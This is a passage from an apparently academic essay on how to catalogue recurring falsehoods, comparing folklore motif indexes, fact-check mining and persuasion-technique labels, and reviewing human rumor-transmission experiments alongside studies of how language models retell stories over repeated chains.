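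Nikolaidis and colleagues don't assume that every labelled paragraph is false, because propagandists often mix false claims with legitimate ones. They also say that their list reflects what media analysts at Western institutions look for. Both points also apply to folklore indexes, so a compiler could not copy such a list and treat it as a catalogue of falsehoods.

### Narratives mined from fact-checks

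Sosnowski and colleagues began with claims that fact-checkers had already judged false. They collected 10,493 articles from 14 European fact-checking organizations and used a language model to pick out the articles in which every claim was false. The model then extracted about 12,300 claims. Another program turned each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and grouped neighboring claims into 122 clusters. The language model then wrote a sentence of no more than 15 words summarizing each cluster.

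The extraction step sometimes produced true statements instead of false ones, a problem that would affect any catalogue compiled this way. For example, fact-checkers had debunked pictures of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat. When asked for the false claim, a model sometimes answered that AI-generated images showed him in the coat, which is true. Including that sentence in a catalogue would lead testers to penalize a correct answer. Sosnowski and colleagues added a step in which the model checks each claim against the article and tries again if necessary.

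They compared the 122 narratives with about 200 that experts had written. They matched each narrative in one list to the nearest in the other, and the average similarity was 0.73. Two general methods for extracting narratives scored between 0.55 and 0.61. The score measures closeness of meaning, not the percentage of narratives the method got right. The high kappa means only that two coders agreed almost completely about which narratives concerned migration, climate change or another broad topic. Nobody tested whether people would have formed the same 122 groups.

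Sosnowski and colleagues discuss the claim that the European Union hides insects in food to trick people into eating them among the narratives about the EU, and the Springfield rumor would presumably go under migration. A folklorist might instead put the insects with the Kentucky Fried Rat, since in both stories people unknowingly eat something disgusting. Some evidence suggests that grouping by embedding misses this kind of relationship. *Large language models for folktale type automation based on motifs* reports that clustering 77 versions of Cinderella by their embeddings produced 26 groups, which differed substantially from the groups produced by comparing motifs.

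This kind of mining is nevertheless cheap and keeps up with the news. Processing all the articles cost about five dollars in model fees, and the narratives shifted from masks to vaccines to Ukraine. A compiler could run such a program every month to collect new material, then have people sort it by plot.

### Elements and frameworks

Samory and Mitra explicitly borrowed from the folklore indexes. They reduced each post title to an agent, an action and a target, then used a program to group the results by meaning. In three of their examples, the CIA provokes fake news, the Drug Enforcement Administration orchestrates a disinformation campaign and the FBI fabricates a hoax. The titles share no words, but all three belong to the motif "governmental agency–controls–communications". Prochaska and colleagues coded much the same elements by hand in the election rumors they studied.

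Twelve motifs are few for about 400,000 posts, and some of the groups are loose. For example, the sample title for "science–uncovers–health threat" is about NASA photographing an enormous UFO in front of the Moon. The program also misses some claims because it discards any result whose only agent is a pronoun, on the grounds that pronouns are too vague to classify. It would have discarded Trump's "they're eating the dogs," the best-known sentence about Springfield.

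Tangherlini's model has a level between single elements and whole plots. He argues that people who tell stories about one subject share a framework of the characters and things that can appear and the ways they can act on each other. Each story uses part of this framework in an order typical of legends: a community, a threat to it, a strategy against the threat, and a result. In one Danish legend, a woman called Else Mikkels steals milk from her neighbors' cows and turns into a hare to avoid being caught. Somebody shoots the hare in the leg, and she has to stay in bed for a long time. The legend is very close to Christiansen's type about the witch that was hurt.

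Many rumors stop after the threat, and Tangherlini suggests that listeners then supply the strategy in real life. In December 2016 a man who had read that Democratic politicians were holding children in a Washington pizza restaurant went there with a gun to free them. The Springfield rumor also stops at the threat, and in the days after the debate people made more than 30 hoax bomb threats against schools and public buildings in the city.

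With this approach, an indexer can classify a claim from a fragment. Half a sentence in a comment thread may not have a recognizable plot, but it can still mention a known character doing a known thing. However, somebody has to build a new framework for each subject. Tangherlini and his colleagues used about two million posts from parenting sites to find one for avoiding vaccination, and more than 3,000 legends to find one for Danish witchcraft. Without a fixed list of categories, it is also hard to count how many kinds of story a model repeats.

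### How well machines assign motifs

A catalogue is more useful if a program can apply it, because testers may have thousands of model outputs to sort. Researchers commonly score such programs with F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that the program flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a program can't get a high score by flagging everything or by flagging only the obvious cases.

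*Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* used 200 motifs from the folklorist Hasan El-Shamy's index of the *Arabian Nights*. Four annotators judged whether particular sentences expressed particular motifs, and found 2,670 expressions. The annotation was necessary because El-Shamy, like most compilers, gave only examples of where each motif appears. He listed 12 pages for vipers, but the researchers found at least 175 places where vipers appear.

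The best program was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained further on annotated sentences. On motifs absent from its training examples, it had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.84, for an F1 of 0.85. Its F1 was 0.90 when a sentence stated the motif in nearly the same words as the index, such as one in which God gives a man seven daughters, and 0.72 when the expression was indirect. One indirect passage describes slave soldiers cutting logs and twisting ropes to build a raft, which an indexer should recognize as "resourcefulness".

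People found the indirect expressions difficult too. The annotators' kappa was 0.85 for the simple expressions and 0.53 for the indirect ones. Some of the program's apparent mistakes may therefore be cases where careful readers would disagree.

The score of 0.85 also depends on the test, in which half of the sentences contained the motif. Only about 1 in 22 of all the sentence-motif pairs that the annotators judged was a real expression. If the program made mistakes at the same rates on those pairs, then in every 1,000 it would find about 39 of the 46 real expressions but wrongly flag about 130 other sentences, so more than three-quarters of its finds would be wrong. A program that searched ordinary chatbot answers for legends would have the same problem, since most answers don't contain one, and somebody would have to check what it flagged.

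In the Cinderella study, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a whole tale and asked whether each of 15 motifs was present. On 13 tales that people had already coded, 98% of its answers matched theirs. The researchers then used it on 110 tales, 33 of them in Slovene. When it answered "no", it often added a useful note, for example that the helper was a cow rather than a bird.

This revealed a weakness in the index. The 15 motifs came from the official description of type 510A, but only three (the cruel stepmother, the stepdaughter heroine and the slipper test) appeared in about two-thirds or more of the tales outside the Slovene collection. Glass shoes were rare. The researchers tried broader headings from Thompson's index, and five reached the same threshold, but the change created new problems. "Victorious youngest child", which replaced "stepdaughter heroine", excluded any child who was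 not the youngest. The model also interpreted the headings literally, so "magic clothes" and "clothes produced by magic" gave different results. A compiler of false claims should expect to rewrite the headings after seeing how the program applies them.

These results are much better than those of a few years ago, although the tasks differ. For *GOLEM*, Yarlott, Acharya and colleagues (2024) collected 26,078 uses of words such as "leprechaun", "golem" or "behemoth" in news texts. Models had to classify each use as invoking the word's cultural associations, forming part of a name, referring directly to the folklore or unrelated to any of these. The best of four models, Llama 2, was right 41% of the time, the same score as always guessing "direct reference", the most common class. It put nearly everything in that class. All four models were small, and the researchers had not trained them for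 the task. Agreement between human annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was above 0.55 for the Irish motifs and above 0.7 for the Jewish and Puerto Rican ones.

Success with folktales may not carry over to misinformation, because folktales state their events fairly openly, while a news article may only hint at a narrative. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested several programs on their own categories. The best F1 score was 0.57 for finding narratives in whole articles, and no program scored above 0.15 for finding sub-narratives in single paragraphs. The strongest model they tried, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, is far behind current ones, so newer models may score higher. But a better model won't remove the disagreement among the coders who supply the correct answers.

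### Three falsehoods that are hard to file

Some of the falsehoods that models repeat have no plot. One is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which appears in some scientific papers although no such technique exists. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (2025), Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri traced it to a 1950s journal that printed "vegetative" in one column and "electron microscopy" in the next. When the pages were digitized, the software read straight across the columns. A translation error may have contributed later, since the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. When Snoswell and his colleagues gave language models passages from the original papers to continue, GPT-3 and some later models produced the phrase.

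A motif index cannot classify this phrase, because nobody in it does anything and the people who repeated it were not telling a story. Strictly, it isn't a claim until somebody writes that they used the technique. It does meet the definition of a recurring falsehood, because people circulated it in print and models produce it again. Its entry should be the exact phrase, with a note on where it came from, so that a simple text search will find every case.

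The seahorse emoji is closer to folklore. Many people are sure that their phones once had one, but it has never been in Unicode, the standard that defines emoji. In 2025 users noticed that chatbots also made this claim. When asked to show the emoji, some models printed a fish or a horse, followed by an apology and several more attempts. Theia Vogel offered two explanations in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). The models may have learned the claim from people who remember the emoji, or they may have inferred it from the many other sea creatures that have emoji, as people may have done. Only the first explanation would make the claim an imitative falsehood.

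The claim that the emoji exists has no plot, so it belongs in a list of beliefs like Hand's collection from North Carolina. But people also tell short stories in which the emoji was on their phone one year and gone the next, with no record that it was ever there. An index could file those stories under a motif of something that disappears without a trace. A catalogue would need both entries, because a model could repeat the belief without the story.

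The tale of the spinach and the decimal point fits a motif index best of the three. According to the tale, people think spinach is exceptionally rich in iron because a nineteenth-century German chemist misplaced a decimal point, making the figure ten times too high. The error supposedly went unnoticed for decades, while Popeye made spinach famous. The British doctor Terence Hamblin told a version of the tale in the *British Medical Journal* in 1981 without giving a source. The criminologist Mike Sutton later looked for the misplaced decimal point and found no evidence of it. In *Academic urban legends* (2014), the Norwegian anthropologist Ole Bjørn Rekdal described how scholars kept repeating the tale, often as a warning against careless scholarship, and cited one another instead of checking it.

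The story that a misplaced decimal point gave spinach its reputation for iron is easy to index by motif because it has an expert, a tiny slip and a huge result. Assigning a verdict is harder. If a user asks whether spinach is unusually rich in iron, a model may answer that this is a myth caused by a misplaced decimal point. A tester whose catalogue contains only the myth about iron will mark the answer as a successful debunking, although the decimal point story is itself a legend. The entry has to list the claims about iron and the decimal point separately, each with its own verdict.

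A motif index can include the spinach tale and the stories about the seahorse emoji, but not the belief that the emoji exists or the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". A catalogue of what models get wrong therefore needs at least two kinds of entry besides plots, one for beliefs and one for fixed phrases.

### Wording instead of plot

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* proposes a different unit: the wording that makes falsehoods persuasive, such as hedges, false presuppositions and invented citations. It argues that models reproduce misinformation by learning this wording, and not just by memorizing false statements. If this is right, a catalogue of plots will miss many falsehoods. For example, a model that has learned the phrase "what doctors won't tell you" could attach it to a remedy that nobody has promoted, producing a claim that no list of legends would include.

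Research on people gives the proposal some support. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), showed people short videos about manipulation techniques, including scapegoating and false choices between two options. Viewers became better at recognizing the techniques in social media posts. Techniques are also practical to work with because they apply to any subject, including breaking news.

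The evidence from models is less favorable. Lin and colleagues tested models with paraphrased and altered questions, and the results suggest that a question's subject mattered more than its phrasing. Their questions were short and neutral, though, so the result may not hold for a long conspiratorial essay.

Classifying by wording also separates claims that belong together. The Facebook post about Springfield cites a chain of acquaintances, while Trump's sentence cites no source. A classification by wording would separate them and group the post with many true reports that people heard from a neighbor. Wording isn't easier to code, either. Coders' agreement on narratives was poor in the study by Nikolaidis and colleagues, but they note that it exceeded the agreement in comparable projects, including one in which coders labeled persuasion techniques. Some falsehoods, such as the seahorse emoji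 and "vegetative electron microscopy," also don't depend on persuasive language.

Wording works better as a second label than as a replacement for plot. Nikolaidis and colleagues used both. They selected articles using a ranking based partly on a program that detects persuasion techniques, then coded them by narrative. A tester could apply both labels to a single legend. "Did immigrants in Springfield eat people's pets?" and "How many pets did the immigrants in Springfield eat?" concern the same story, but only the second presupposes that the story is true. If a model answers the first correctly and replies to the second with a number, the wording has caused the failure, and an entry that recorded only the plot would not show this.

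## Leveling, sharpening and assimilation in human rumor

The Facebook post about Springfield mentioned one dead cat, while the version in the presidential debate had dogs and cats. A type index puts both under one heading but doesn't show how a story changes from one form to another. Psychologists have studied such changes with transmission chains, in which each person retells the version received from the person before, as in the game of telephone. The researchers then compare the versions.

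### Bartlett's readers

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett used a method he named serial reproduction, in which one person read a short text and wrote it down from memory, and the next person read that version and did the same. He got the idea from his friend, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who suggested that he try a parlor game called Russian Scandal. In *Experiments on Remembering*, Bartlett (1932) explained that many people in succession shape the final form of a rumor, so he wanted to see the combined effect of their changes.

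Bartlett's best-known text was a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", which he chose because it would puzzle English readers. Two young men go to a river to hunt seals, and warriors in a canoe ask them to join a raid. One goes. During the fighting he hears that he has been hit, though he feels nothing, and he realizes that his companions are ghosts. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies. In a related experiment, Bartlett had each person retell the story several times on their own. *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (Wagoner, 2015) describes how they turned seal hunting into fishing and canoes into boats, and gradually lost the place names. One reader, unable to see why a wounded man would feel nothing, decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan.

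Bartlett expected familiar material to survive better. He gave a newspaper report of a cricket match to men who followed the sport, and was surprised when they made almost every possible mistake.

Ost and Costall (2002), in *Misremembering Bartlett*, argue that neither Bartlett's results nor his theory supports the common textbook claim that he showed memory to be always unreliable, although he sometimes wrote as if they did. In an earlier book he had called stories "remarkably persistent" within a group. According to his theory, people change a story when it doesn't match what they already know, and otherwise leave it fairly intact. Psychologists later tested this by passing "The Vanishing Hitchhiker", the legend that Baughman indexed, and "The War of the Ghosts" down 16 chains of five students. Averaged over the five positions, the students kept 24% of the details of the legend and 21%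 of those in "The War of the Ghosts", a small difference in the direction Bartlett's theory predicts. They kept much more of the broad themes of both stories, averaging 64% when they imagined writing for a police officer and 55% when they imagined writing for a friend.

The number of people in a chain matters more than the number of retellings. *Bartlett revisited* compared the two using lists of words. The number of correct words stayed constant when one person recalled a list repeatedly, but fell sharply when people passed the list to each other.

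### A picture passed by word of mouth

Bartlett's participants worked alone and on paper. During the Second World War, the American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, who were worried about the effect of rumors on morale, ran experiments in which participants passed information along a chain by speaking. They described the results in *The Basic Psychology of Rumor* (1945; reprinted in Schramm, *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, 1960) and in a book, *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947).

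They projected a slide of a fairly dramatic scene onto a screen. Someone who could see it described about twenty details of it to a participant who could not. That participant repeated the description to a second, who repeated it to a third, and so on through six or seven people, none of whom had seen the picture. An audience of 20 to 300 people could compare each version with the slide. More than forty groups took part, including students, soldiers, schoolchildren and police officers.

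In the 11 experiments for which Allport and Postman plotted a curve, about 70% of the details disappeared over five or six tellings. The loss was fastest at first, and the last two versions in a chain were more alike than any earlier pair. A short statement is easy to repeat word for word, so an account that has shrunk to a sentence or two tends to stop changing. One of their examples from outside the laboratory was the slogan "The Russians are nationalizing their women".

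Allport and Postman called this loss of details leveling. In sharpening, the few details that survive become more prominent. In one chain, every participant repeated that a man was "remonstrating" with a boy who was stealing, apparently because the unusual word caught their attention. Sharpening could also increase the number of things or add movement, as when participants described one large man in the picture as four men, or a stationary subway train as moving.

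In assimilation, tellers change details to fit what they expect, believe or feel. One slide showed a Red Cross truck loaded with explosives, but participants usually reported medical supplies. They changed the kilometers on signposts to miles and moved a drugstore from the middle of a block to the corner, where Americans expected to find one. When police officers formed the chain, they came to center the story on the policeman in the picture and side with him.

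### Scoring an invented rumor

This invented message has ten details: "On Tuesday evening a man left a blue bag by the ticket machine at Hill Street station. A guard took it to the lost property office and found a sandwich and an umbrella in it." The details are the time, the man, the bag, its color, the ticket machine, the station, the guard, the lost property office, the sandwich and the umbrella.

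The first listener says, "A man left a bag at Hill Street station, and a guard took it away. There was an umbrella in it." The next listener says, "A man left a bag at Hill Street station. The police took it away because there was a gun in it."

| Version | Details kept | Altered | Lost | Added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First retelling | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Second retelling | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

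The first retelling shows leveling, which can be scored as the share of the original details that a retelling keeps. That share is 50% for the first retelling and 30% for the second.

The first retelling also sharpens the umbrella. Sharpening is harder to score because every detail that survives takes up more of a shorter message. The original has 35 words and the first retelling has 21, so the share of any phrase that survives unchanged, such as "Hill Street station", grows by a factor of 35/21, or about 1.7. The umbrella went from two words out of 35 to a sentence of six words out of 21, so its share grew by a factor of five. A scorer should count only the growth beyond 1.7 as evidence that the teller has emphasized something.

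The second retelling shows assimilation. People expect the police to deal with suspicious bags in stations and such bags to contain weapons, so the guard becomes the police and the umbrella becomes a gun. The teller also adds a reason for removing the bag. Allport and Postman would have counted the reason as sharpening, because they included explanations in that category, but in a score sheet it is simpler to count it as an addition.

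Two scorers could reasonably disagree about the gun. One might count it as an altered umbrella, while the other might count the umbrella as lost and the gun as added. The second scorer would record one altered detail instead of two, six lost instead of five, and two added instead of one. Only the number of details kept would be the same. A study therefore needs a written rule for substitutions, and the share of details kept is the safest score to compare between studies.

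Assimilation can also be described mathematically. Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, model a listener as weighing how well a word fits the sound against how likely the word is to be said. Suppose a listener hears that someone bought a "bear" or a "pear" at a farmers' market. The sound fits "bear" perfectly (1) and "pear" slightly less well (0.8), but before hearing the word, the listener gave "pear" a probability of 0.9 and "bear" 0.1. Multiplying fit by prior probability gives 0.1 for "bear" and 0.72 for "pear", so the listener should believe the word was "pear" with a probability of 0.72/0.82, or 88%.

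If each person in a chain does this and passes on the result, the listeners' expectations influence every retelling, while the original message is heard only at the first step. Under certain conditions, the versions people produce after enough retellings depend only on their prior expectations. The last version in a long chain may therefore be better evidence about the tellers than about the event. Real rumor chains rarely meet those conditions exactly, since people differ in their expectations and can check some details.

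### Where the laboratory differs from life

Allport and Postman listed five differences between their experiments and everyday rumor. Participants spoke in front of an audience, were told to be accurate, could not ask questions, repeated the story almost immediately, and had no personal stake in it. They argued that all of these except the ban on questions would make the laboratory versions more accurate than real rumors. But they found that people gave about twice as many details without an audience, so stage fright or caution may account for some of the 70% loss.

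Allport and Postman also denied that rumors grow like snowballs, but one of their own examples seems to have done so. A coal ship sank by accident near the Cape Cod Canal, and people in New England turned this into a story about a torpedoed American ship with thousands of nurses aboard. They said that nearly all exaggeration sharpens something in the original situation, but there were no nurses in the original situation.

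The three processes overlap, as Allport and Postman acknowledged. Sharpening is partly what remains after leveling, and they used assimilation to explain both which details survive and how those details change. A researcher can use these labels to describe almost any retelling afterwards, which makes them convenient for coding but poor for prediction. Before the razor, the drugstore or the nurses appeared in a retelling, a researcher could not have predicted from the labels alone which detail would change.

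Later research has restored some of the conversation that the experiments removed. The American psychologist Nicholas DiFonzo and the Australian psychologist Prashant Bordia see rumor as a way for people to work out together what is going on. DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, defines it partly by its function, which is to help people make sense of an unclear or threatening situation and manage the risk. They have also studied an internet group that discussed one rumor for six days. DiFonzo, Bourgeois and colleagues (2013), *Rumor clustering, consensus, and polarization*, used networked computers to study groups whose members exchanged rumors with each other. Unlike a participant in a one-way chain, someone in a discussion can supply a missing detail, doubt a claim or ask where it came from.

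Real rumors can also be accurate. According to RIT's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them*, DiFonzo and Bordia surveyed employees and interviewed public relations professionals about rumors at work, and found most of the rumors to be 95 percent accurate. That figure is probably too high, because people may remember the rumors that came true better than the ones that didn't. Still, the sociologist Theodore Caplow, who recorded rumors in an American regiment in the Pacific during World War II, found that soldiers heard accurate rumors of every major operation before the officers announced it. Employees and soldiers hear the same rumor from several people, some of whom have seen the orders.

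Allport and Postman defined a rumor as a claim that circulates without "secure standards of evidence". They said that when a report stays accurate, people usually have some such standard to consult. This may well be true, but it nearly makes rumors inaccurate by definition. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that accounts lose detail quickly when each person hears them once, from one other person, and can't check them.

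### The basic law of rumor

Allport and Postman also proposed a rule for how widely a rumor spreads, which they called the basic law of rumor. In their book they wrote it as

R ~ i × a

where R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned and a is the ambiguity of the evidence. Because the two factors multiply, there should be no rumor if either is zero. Their example was the price of camels in Afghanistan, which is ambiguous to most Americans but of no importance to them. The Detroit rumor about the black case had plenty of both, since the election mattered to millions of people and the video didn't show what was inside.

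They adapted the law from Douglas McGregor's work on how people make predictions rather than deriving it from data on rumors. Their own best evidence was about belief in rumors rather than their spread. On 20 February 1942 they asked about 200 students whether American losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the official report had stated, and 68% said yes. Three days later President Roosevelt denied the rumors in a broadcast. Among similar students questioned afterward, about 44% of those who had heard or read the speech believed the losses were greater, compared with about two-thirds of those who had not. The speech seems to have reduced belief in the rumors by making the facts less ambiguous. But the students chose whether to listen, and those who did may have trusted the government more to begin with.

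Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, tested the law in a girls' school. Teachers asked a few girls whether they knew anything about some missing examination papers, and the principal removed pupils from certain classes without explanation. The planted rumor spread far more among girls for whom the issue was important, who also invented many more new rumors. This supports the law's claim about importance, but not its claim that importance and ambiguity multiply. A test of that claim would have to vary the two separately and show that each matters more when the other is high.

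In the same experiment, Schachter and Burdick found "absolutely no indication of distortion" in the rumor they had planted, contrary to what transmission-chain experiments would suggest. The rumor was short, and the girls could hear it from several friends and discuss it. A single school is not much evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that the 70% figure applies to brief claims in a close community.

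Researchers also had difficulty measuring importance, and the law left out emotion. The American psychologist Ralph Rosnow concluded in the 1990s that rumors spread when people are anxious and uncertain and find the rumor believable. Very anxious people are also less careful about whether the rumors they pass on are plausible. Rosnow's version fits the later evidence better, but it has more parts and no simple formula, so the law is now best treated as a rough guide to which subjects are likely to attract rumors.

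### How textbooks changed the razor result

One of Allport and Postman's slides showed a subway car in which a white man holding a razor argued with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with this slide, the last participant reported that the Black man held the razor. Allport and Postman attributed this to a stereotype and cautioned that it could happen even among people who were not hostile to Black people.

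The result became famous in the study of eyewitness testimony, where some writers wrongly described it as an experiment on people who had looked at the picture. The participants who moved the razor had only heard about the scene, so the experiment does not directly show what an eyewitness would see or remember. *Cite unseen* (Treadway and McCloskey, 1987) documented these inaccurate accounts. *Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance* (Treadway and McCloskey, 1989) adds that many people, relying on such accounts, had cited the experiment as proof that stereotypes cause eyewitnesses to make dramatic errors.

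Other retellings left out how often the change occurred. The caption to Macmillan's *Spreading Rumors*, a textbook illustration, correctly mentions that people passed the story on, but it states that the man with the razor was "eventually" remembered as Black and omits that this didn't happen in many of the chains.

Even "more than half" is easy to misread, because it counts chains rather than people. Suppose that each of six people in a chain has an 11% chance of moving the razor to the Black man, and that nobody ever moves it back. The chance that it stays with the white man throughout is 0.89 to the sixth power, or about 50%. So the mistake could appear in about half of the final versions even though each person had only an 11% chance of making it.

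The textbook version leaves out "more than half", which is an example of leveling. The eyewitness version looks like assimilation, because writers on testimony turned a study of hearsay into the kind of experiment they were used to reading. These writers could have looked up the original, unlike the participants in a chain.

### What people remember and pass on

Researchers try to predict which details will survive by studying content biases, which are tendencies to remember and pass on some kinds of content more than others. Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2015) ran the best test with urban legends, in *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex*. They had 106 people rate 17 legends, and used the ratings to choose two that were mainly social, two about threats to survival, and two that combined both. One of the social legends was about a father and daughter who unknowingly have cybersex with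 each other. For comparison, they used a description of how Cheddar Gorge, in England, was formed. All the texts had about 90 words and five or six central statements.

Sixty people then formed 20 chains of three. Each person read four texts on a computer, one of each kind, and typed what they remembered without knowing that anyone else would read it. The researchers scored the percentage of central statements that remained and ignored background details. The social and combined legends were preserved equally well, the survival legends less well, and the gorge text least well. Adding a threat to a social story therefore did not help preserve it.

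This is good evidence that the social legends were easier to remember than the survival legends, but there were only two of each, so something else about those particular stories could explain the difference. The comparison with the gorge passage is weaker evidence because that passage has no characters or plot, and people may have remembered the legends better because they were stories.

The wording changed in ways that fit Allport and Postman's account. One legend ended with a boy who had "apparently" been attacked as part of a gang initiation. In most chains "apparently" disappeared within two retellings, so a report of what somebody believed became a statement of fact. In some chains "attacked" became "stabbed" or "murdered". For anyone compiling false claims, the loss of a hedge matters more than the loss of background details, because a statement that is defensible with the hedge may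 be false without it.

People don't necessarily pass on the stories they remember best. In a separate experiment, 30 people ranked the legends by how much they wanted to read them and pass them on. Stubbersfield and colleagues found no significant difference between the types, though with so few participants they could have missed a modest one. Other biases may depend on having an audience. Anthony Lyons and Yoshihisa Kashima found that participants in transmission chains favored details consistent with a stereotype only when they knew they were communicating with somebody.

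Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) found in *The sky is falling* that bad events survived retelling better than good ones, and that people tended to interpret ambiguous events negatively. A similar bias may explain why, in a wartime collection of 1,000 rumors, two-thirds expressed hostility to some group, a quarter expressed fear and only 2% expressed a wish. Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues found that Americans favored disgusting stories while Indians did not, although both favored amusing ones.

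The case for counterintuitive content is weaker. A story is thought to be easier to remember if it breaks one or two basic expectations about the world, as when a dead woman asks for a lift, but is otherwise ordinary. Several experiments have found this effect, but others suggest that it depends on how coherent the story is. In Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017), *Cognitive Evolution and the Transmission of Popular Narratives*, only 6% of 254 urban legends had a counterintuitive element, while 78% had emotional content, most often amusement, 77% had social information and 27% had information about survival. The sample had no failed stories for comparison, so these percentages don't show what made the legends successful. Social information, for example, would also be common in failed stories, because most stories are about people.

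### Describing a story and describing a change

Leveling, sharpening and assimilation describe how a story changes from one version to another, so a researcher needs both versions and must know which came first. A motif index describes what is in a single version. An archivist can give "The Vanishing Hitchhiker" its number after reading one text, but could not tell from that text whether an earlier teller had left out the color of the woman's dress. Content biases, by contrast, are claims about which stories and details will last.

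The two kinds of description can also vary independently. If a teller sets the invented rumor about the bag in a different station, a scorer would record an altered detail, but the motifs stay the same. If a teller changes the umbrella to a gun, the account of lost property becomes a rumor about a crime, which belongs under a different heading. A catalogue of recurring falsehoods therefore needs headings for content and, where an earlier version is known, a separate note of what later tellers dropped, emphasized or changed.

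The earlier version of a rumor is often unknown. The debate version of the Springfield rumor may have drawn on the Facebook post, the call to the police about geese, both or neither. Classifying its plural animals as sharpening assumes that the story grew from the single cat in the Facebook post. The problem is worse for a chatbot's answer, since the training corpus may contain thousands of versions of a story, but researchers can avoid it by giving a model a known text to retell.

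## What changes when language models retell a story

Bartlett's method needs little change to work with a language model. A researcher asks the model to summarize a text, rephrase it or pass it on, then enters the output in a new session with the same instruction, and repeats this as often as needed. The model has no memory of earlier sessions, so each version depends only on the previous version, the instruction, and what the model learned in training.

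### What an early ChatGPT kept

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, used the version of ChatGPT online on 9 January 2023. They took stories from five earlier experiments on people and preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. For each experiment they ran five chains of three steps, with a slightly different procedure for the fourth experiment, and coded which pieces of the original information each retelling contained.

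In all five, ChatGPT favored the same kinds of content as people had. The effects below are differences in the share of information that survived.

| Content that survived better | Compared with | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 6 percentage points |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 points |
| Social information, such as an affair | Nonsocial information, such as the weather | 32 points |
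| Threats, such as a shoe strap that can sprain an ankle | Other statements about the same product | 52 points |
| Negative, social or biologically counterintuitive details in two invented creation myths | Other details in the myths | 8 points |

The second experiment reused a story by Bebbington and colleagues about a girl who flies to Australia. The story contains some ambiguous details, such as a man "taking" an old woman's bag, which could mean he is carrying it for her or stealing it. ChatGPT mostly interpreted these details negatively, as people had.

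ChatGPT's results differed from the human results in two small ways. ChatGPT kept gossip better than other social information, while people had kept both equally well. From the first step, it also favored stereotypical details, whereas people at the start of a chain had favored details that contradicted the stereotype.

Most of the change came in the first step, and the next two versions were each nearly the same as the one before. One summary was therefore enough to produce the biases, and the later steps added little evidence. The five chains in each experiment were not very independent, because ChatGPT gave similar outputs each time. Three of the experiments used only one story, so something particular to that story could explain the result, as with the two social legends that Stubbersfield and colleagues tested on people.

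The prompt began, "Please summarize this story making sure to make it shorter," and added that ChatGPT could omit information. Because the prompt required leveling, the amount lost doesn't show what the model would do unprompted. The experiments do show which details survived, which is part of sharpening. Only the ambiguous details tested assimilation.

### Where long chains settle

Three steps are too few to show where a story ends up. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. Each chain began with one of 20 texts written by people, and the model was told to rephrase the text, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it. They ran five chains for each combination of model, task and text, 1,800 in all. At every step, programs scored the text for toxicity, positivity,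 reading difficulty and length.

They were looking for attractors, stable forms toward which different texts drift. To find one, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

final value = I + s × initial value

Here I is the intercept of the line and s is its slope. If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads toward I / (1 − s), the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − s. Suppose a model turns texts of 500 characters into texts of 850, and texts of 2,000 characters into texts of 1,300. Then s is 0.3 and I is 700, so the attractor is at 1,000 characters and has a strength of 0.7. One more step should bring the longer text down to about 1,090.

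Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell almost to zero. Attraction was weakest when models rephrased the text and strongest when they continued it, so the original text had less influence when the task was looser. Some changes took many steps to appear. Reading difficulty, for example, could be almost unchanged after one step but very different at the end.

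A single line doesn't always describe the outcome well, because with both Llama models the positivity scores gathered around two values. Chains can also fail to settle on one version. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that repeatedly paraphrased texts ended up alternating between two forms. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a study of how models rewrite computer programs, describes the same result as frequent but not universal.

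Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains on a more recent model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, with 100 chains of 100 steps for each text. In one experiment, they wrote ten passages about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same facts but different degrees of certainty, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a 0-to-10 scale of expressed certainty, the passages began 4.81 points apart and finished 0.60 apart, at around 4.4. By the measure that Perez and colleagues used, this is an attractor with a strength of roughly 0.9.

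In the human chains that Stubbersfield and colleagues ran, "apparently" tended to disappear, which made the story sound more certain. Gemini also made cautious passages more confident, but it toned down claims that were too strong. A rumor repeated through a chain of models could therefore end up sounding more measured than the original without being any better supported.

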